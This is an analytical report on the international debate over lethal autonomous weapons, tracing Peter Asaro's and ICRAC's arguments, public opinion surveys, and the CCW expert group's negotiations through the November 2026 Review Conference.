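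Horowitz answered that nothing in the Martens Clause excludes weighing costs and benefits, and that some people see protecting lives as a moral matter. He has a point, which also applies to Asaro. A parent who wants an autonomous gun to guard their daughter's ship is not being amoral. If only objections counted as expressions of conscience, no poll could count in favour of the weapons.

### Whether Asaro can do without polls

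In 2014 Asaro had treated what people feel about these weapons as an empirical question, and one of his arguments for a ban relied on the answer. He therefore cannot dismiss surveys just because their results are unwelcome. He did not quite do so, since he asked delegates to consult legal and ethical experts and their own consciences "in addition to" polls. He could also say that his argument was about moral feelings, which a question about approving a weapons programme does not isolate. But then he needs surveys that do, and until they exist his argument from sentiment is unproven. His claims about rights and dignity are unaffected because their truth does not depend on public opinion.

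The experts Asaro recommended were not much help. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, was one of those who had spoken that morning. In *The right to life and the Martens Clause* (2015), Lin called surveys "important data-points" but warned that the public can be uninformed or simply unethical, as when it supports racist policies. He agreed with Asaro on both points.

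Lin was more doubtful about the moral case. Critics of autonomous weapons say that a decision to kill demands respect for the victim, which a machine cannot have. Lin replied that soldiers seldom reflect on an enemy's moral worth before they fire, and that nobody expects respect from a bullet. He also asked why a clean shot from a machine should be less dignified than being blown apart by a person. He offered two German precedents for putting dignity above security. In 2004 the courts struck down a law that allowed broad eavesdropping in suspects' homes. In 2006 they struck down another that let the air force shoot down hijacked airliners, partly because it treated the passengers as objects and weighed their lives against others'. But he admitted that the parallels might not be obvious, since autonomous weapons do not involve spying in private homes or sacrificing innocent people. He considered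 the appeals to dignity and the Martens Clause reasonable but not yet developed enough to justify a ban.

The same day, the U.S. Delegation (2015) held to its 2014 view of the clause and argued that a weapon is lawful unless a rule prohibits it. On that reading, even unanimous public disgust would not make autonomous weapons illegal. Russia disagreed, calling the clause a norm of customary law and a significant barrier to developing such weapons. Greece was uneasy about machines making life-and-death decisions. It saw no legal basis other than the clause for banning weapons that obeyed the law of war, but doubted that such a general principle was enough.

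The Americans conceded that humanity and public conscience are relevant to the ethics of these weapons and may, over time, indicate emerging norms. Polls can therefore still be used politically, to help persuade a government to sign a treaty, which is closer to how Asaro used the clause in 2014.

### Later surveys

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots later paid the polling company Ipsos for much larger surveys. In December 2018, 61% of respondents in 26 countries opposed the weapons and 22% supported them, as Human Rights Watch (2019) reported. Two years later, in 28 countries, the figures were 62% and 21%, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021). Amnesty International reports that two-thirds of opponents in the 2018 poll were concerned that the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill, and 54% that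 they would be unaccountable. These reasons came from people who opposed the weapons, which is the connection Asaro had asked for. But the polls again measured opposition in general, which Horowitz had never denied existed.

Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues later found that context matters outside the United States too. In *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons*, they tested two kinds of information in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Telling people about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected support similarly in all four countries, but whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. The study fills part of the gap that Carpenter had noticed in Horowitz's design.

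*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports the most informative recent survey. In early 2026, 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). In every country, the lowest-rated use was a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention. Even so, its average rating was at least 4, the midpoint of the scale, in every country except the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89.

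The same people also said how far they agreed that machines should never decide over life and death without human control. The answers are hard to reconcile with their ratings of the weapon:

| Country | Machines should never decide over life and death (average agreement, 1–7) | Autonomous defence system (average rating, 1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 6.17 | 4.15 |
| France | 6.12 | 4.42 |

Many Germans and French people probably endorsed Asaro's principle almost without reservation and still found a weapon that violates it tolerable. Jungherr and colleagues found that people with stronger objections of principle rated the system lower, but the association between believing that AI benefits society and rating the system higher was about four times as strong. The researchers suspect that objections of principle would matter more if the question described an attack instead of a defence.

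Asaro was right that moral objection to machines that kill is widespread, and later polls document it better than the survey he cited. But the evidence favours Horowitz's view that the objection weakens when people consider a particular weapon with a useful purpose.

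## The 2019 statements on human control and the talks that produced no treaty

By 2019 the diplomats in Geneva were talking less about how to define autonomous weapons and more about how people should control them. They were now meeting in the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). The CCW's members set it up after the informal meetings of 2014, 2015 and 2016, and it is open to every member, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The GGE could agree on formal conclusions and recommendations by consensus, but it had no mandate to negotiate a treaty. Asaro's colleagues spoke for ICRAC in 2016 and 2018, and he delivered its statements of 26 March and 19 August 2019.

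### Control by design and control in use

In March ICRAC (2019) welcomed the change of subject, though Asaro said that states wanting genuine human control "would not be using autonomous weapons systems". He then distinguished control in use from control by design, following the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons, a group of researchers. Control in use is what the operator must do while choosing and attacking a target, and the law on targeting governs it. Control by design requires engineers to build the weapon so that it cannot operate without meaningful human control.

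An army could satisfy one requirement and fail the other. A well-designed console is little help to an operator who has to approve a new target every few seconds. ICRAC wanted states to learn from more than thirty years of research on how people supervise machines, and it praised British and Dutch papers on military control without accepting every detail. It considered phrases like "human in the loop" too simple. A person can be in the loop and know almost nothing about the target. But a treaty could not describe every weapon in every situation either, so Asaro offered three general conditions as a starting point:

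1. A commander or operator has full awareness of the target area for each attack, and can notice and react to anything that has changed since the planning.
2. That person actively thinks about every attack, with enough time to consider what the target is, whether attacking it is necessary and appropriate, and what incidental or accidental harm is likely.
3. There is a way to suspend or abort every attack quickly.

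### Testing the conditions on a ship's gun

The Phalanx, the naval gun that Heyns mentioned in 2013, is a good test because navies have used it for decades and it fires mainly at missiles, which carry no people. It probably meets the third condition, since the crew can switch it off, although it may fire a burst before anyone reacts. The first condition is harder to judge. The crew can watch the sky around the ship on radar and there are usually few civilians nearby, but "full" awareness is hard to achieve when a friendly aircraft might stray into range.

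The gun's automatic mode fails the second condition. A missile flying near the speed of sound covers the last three kilometres in about nine seconds, so nobody has time to deliberate about what it is. ICRAC asked for clear judgements about every attack "at the time of that attack", so the captain's deliberation before switching the gun to automatic does not meet the condition. A navy could argue that this earlier deliberation is enough, much as Sassòli argued in 2014 that people can set the parameters beforehand. The condition still applies when the gun only defends the ship, because Article 49 of the 1977 protocol counts defensive violence as an attack.

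ICRAC's design requirement is less clear because Asaro stated it in two ways. He said that the design must make a weapon incapable of operating without meaningful human control. He also said that states should prohibit a weapon if its design makes sufficient control impossible. A gun with automatic and manual settings fails the first version because it can fire without anyone's decision, but it passes the second because the crew can choose to control it. Under the second version, a navy could keep the gun but would have to leave it on manual, where it would stop far fewer missiles.

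A loitering munition such as the Harpy would do worse. Whoever launches it may not know which radar it will attack or who will be nearby, so it has trouble meeting the first condition as well as the second.

Read literally, the conditions would forbid the way armed forces use some weapons already in service. No autonomous weapon could meet the second condition, because autonomous weapons by definition choose their own targets. A treaty containing all three conditions would amount to the ban campaigners had wanted since 2013. ICRAC could avoid forbidding the current use of ship defences by exempting weapons that fire only at incoming munitions. The two-tier approach it supported in 2025 would have that effect, since it lets supervised machines attack military objects.

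### The objections of August 2019

Five months later the GGE's chair circulated draft conclusions for the group, and Asaro responded to them at informal consultations. ICRAC (2019) first objected that the draft aimed only at a "Normative Framework" of unstated legal status. ICRAC wanted states to adopt the goal of a legally binding instrument and begin discussing its contents. Asaro added that "normativity" could also refer to moral norms, and asked for a wider discussion of ethics, particularly human dignity.

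Second, he objected that the "Guiding Principles" were meant to guide the group's discussions and "were never meant to be a goal or outcome". Third, he said the draft did not mention human control in any form, although many states considered it central. ICRAC had written a white paper on what makes control meaningful, and it proposed that a treaty oblige states to ensure that weapons have the necessary elements of control.

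States nevertheless adopted eleven guiding principles that year. One holds that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines. That rules out very little, since a government can name a responsible commander for almost any weapon. The principles did lead to further work by the GGE, which India said in 2026 had made them more concrete. But India also wanted future meetings to discuss how each country was implementing the principles, which comes close to treating them as the outcome of the talks, as Asaro had feared.

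### The mandates from 2021 to 2025

The Sixth Review Conference extended the group's work in December 2021, and the group met for ten days in 2022, according to the *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) by the GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). In May 2023 the group concluded that states must comply with international law throughout a weapon's life cycle, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023). This added little, since no state had claimed otherwise.

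The mandate that states agreed on in November 2023 went further. They told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The GGE could therefore work on the contents of a possible treaty without deciding whether the result would be one. Asaro had objected to this ambiguity in 2019, but without it Russia and the United States would probably not have agreed to discuss a text. It was the group's first three-year mandate, and states hoped the group would finish its work by the end of 2025, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*.

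The new chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced a rolling text in 2024, a working draft that he revised from session to session. At the September 2025 session, delegates were still arguing about what "context-appropriate human judgment and control" meant, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). At the same session, 42 states made a joint statement calling for negotiations. The 18 December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) described an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. Part of that sentence was in square brackets, which mark wording still in dispute.

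Meanwhile the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote, so no country has a veto, had opened its own informal consultations in New York, but these did not become a rival negotiation. In November 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee passed a resolution that only encouraged states to "conduct further exchanges". The campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, was disappointed that the resolution did not schedule more consultations or reflect most countries' wish to negotiate.

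### What Asaro said in New York

Asaro delivered two ICRAC statements at those consultations on 13 May 2025. In the one on ethics, he complained that the GGE had long neglected the subject, but he praised one passage of the rolling text. The chair had issued a new version of the text the day before, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025). The passage would require states to ensure that a human assesses legal obligations and "ethical considerations", especially the effects of letting a weapon select and engage targets. This was far weaker than the conditions of 2019, because a commander could make such an assessment once, before launch, without considering each attack.

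ICRAC's *Statement on Technical Considerations in Open Informal Meeting at UNGA 1st Committee* (2025) dealt with a different question, whether the weapons would work. In it, Asaro said that methods for verifying and validating AI systems "do not yet exist, if they are possible at all". A system that learns from past data may predict badly when a battle changes, and good, recent data are hard to collect in a war zone. Developers therefore have to update the system often and retest it after each substantial update, which may break something that worked before. Generative AI, which ICRAC expected armies to connect to these weapons, also produces false results that look accurate. ICRAC held that developers can manage such errors but never eliminate them.

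The statement also returned to the danger of escalation, which Asaro had raised in 2015. A faulty sensor could report an attack that is not happening, and machines could respond before anyone notices the mistake. Leaders who do not understand their own weapons may overestimate them and strike first. ICRAC also argued that a precise weapon can still be used against the wrong people, and that without binding limits nothing would stop armies from prioritizing speed and scale.

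Its evidence for this last point came from current wars, where AI systems list targets faster than people can check them. Those systems are not autonomous weapons if a person still decides on each strike. The example supports ICRAC's demand for enough time to deliberate, but a treaty limited to autonomous weapons would not cover such systems.

Russia took nearly the opposite view at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, though it was not replying to ICRAC. According to an automatic transcript of that meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, the Russian delegate said that existing law applies fully to weapons with AI and that such weapons can significantly reduce the harm done in war. He saw no convincing case for new prohibitions and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control.

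A stronger reply would begin from ICRAC's own premise. If nobody can test a weapon well enough to know what it will do among civilians, then a commander who uses it there breaks existing law, and an Article 36 review conducted honestly would reject it. The technical objection does not apply to a simple weapon that engineers can test thoroughly, such as a gun that tracks fast objects approaching a ship. So unreliability alone does not justify a ban on all autonomous weapons, and ICRAC's claim about verification is too broad because it does not hold for the simplest ones.

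But this reply depends on governments reviewing their own weapons honestly, and few of them conduct formal reviews. It also doesn't address escalation. A weapon could obey the law of armed conflict every time it fires and still start a war by reacting to a false alarm. Because no country can remove that risk by restraining only itself, escalation is ICRAC's best technical argument for an international agreement.

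### The report of September 2026

At the start of the GGE's final year, the chair warned that progress was urgently needed (Le Poidevin 2026, Reuters). By August, more than 70 states, 66 of them members of the CCW, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years.

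In den Bosch called the agreed elements "a monumental result". They include measures on risk and accountability, and a description of autonomous weapons, which the group had failed for years to agree on. They also require control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict. This requirement at least partly met Asaro's 2019 complaint, because Russia and the United States had now accepted wording on human control that the 2019 chair had left out.

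The price was high, however. Austria told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Brazil listed some of the losses:

- the references to reliability and predictability
- the reference to traceability, meaning the ability to reconstruct how a weapon was used
- clear language on prohibitions, which the final version diluted

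ICRAC's technical statement focused mainly on reliability and predictability. Panama regretted that ethical considerations were also missing, so the wording that Asaro praised in 2025 had apparently been removed. Italy described the agreed form of control as something that people exercise "directly or indirectly". Indirect control would presumably allow a commander to set limits in advance and leave the individual attacks to the machine, which the three conditions exclude.

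The group also failed to agree on when a state must review a weapon again after modifying it. France and the United States both said this question was unresolved. ICRAC had raised the same problem about updates. It matters more for software that changes every few weeks than for a gun that stays the same for years.

### Whether to negotiate

The report left the next step to the Seventh Review Conference in November. The governments that spoke in September mostly agreed that the CCW was the right place for the work but disagreed about what it should involve. Austria, Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa wanted a mandate to negotiate. Panama doubted that a group that only repeated ten years of discussion was worth the cost, and proposed cutting it to five days of meetings if states gave it another similar mandate. Switzerland wanted a binding instrument but could accept one with both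 binding and non-binding parts.

The United States wanted the group to have several years to work out in more detail how existing law applies, and to let states voluntarily exchange information about their own practice. India supported further deliberation and warned against stigmatising new technology. China asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone. Britain wanted one with broad support but did not say whether it should be a mandate to negotiate.

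Singapore made the most careful case for waiting. It shared the hope for binding rules, but argued that a treaty would hardly work if the states most capable of building these weapons stayed out. South Korea likewise wanted all the major states in the process. The argument is serious because a ban among countries that have no such weapons changes little on the battlefield. But it also gives the most capable states a reason to keep refusing. The September report shows the drawbacks of their participation too, although it records commitments that they might have ignored if other countries had written them alone.

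In October seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, then suggested 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. On 29 October 163 countries in the General Assembly voted for a resolution on the weapons. By the middle of the Review Conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

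### What the Review Conference decided

The conference met from 16 November 2026 and ended in the early hours of Saturday the 21st. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Løvold, who works for the advocacy group Lex International, describes how the text then became weaker. A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had majority support early in the week. By Friday night its supporters had offered "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At around two in the morning the draft still included the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and they had been removed by half past three.

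States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. The rules could be legally binding or optional, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). The agreement goes further than the 2023 mandate, which covered only elements of an instrument, but it leaves open the legal status that Asaro had asked the GGE to settle seven years earlier. Any member can still block either the text or its adoption as a protocol.

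The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, called the mandate a significant step forward in a release reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged to the Associated Press that one could see the glass as half empty (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

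Løvold concluded that states serious about binding rules must now pursue them outside the CCW. A group of governments did this in 1997, when they completed a treaty against anti-personnel mines without the United States, Russia or China. About 160 countries eventually joined it. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the treaty because of the threat from Russia, which had never accepted the ban.
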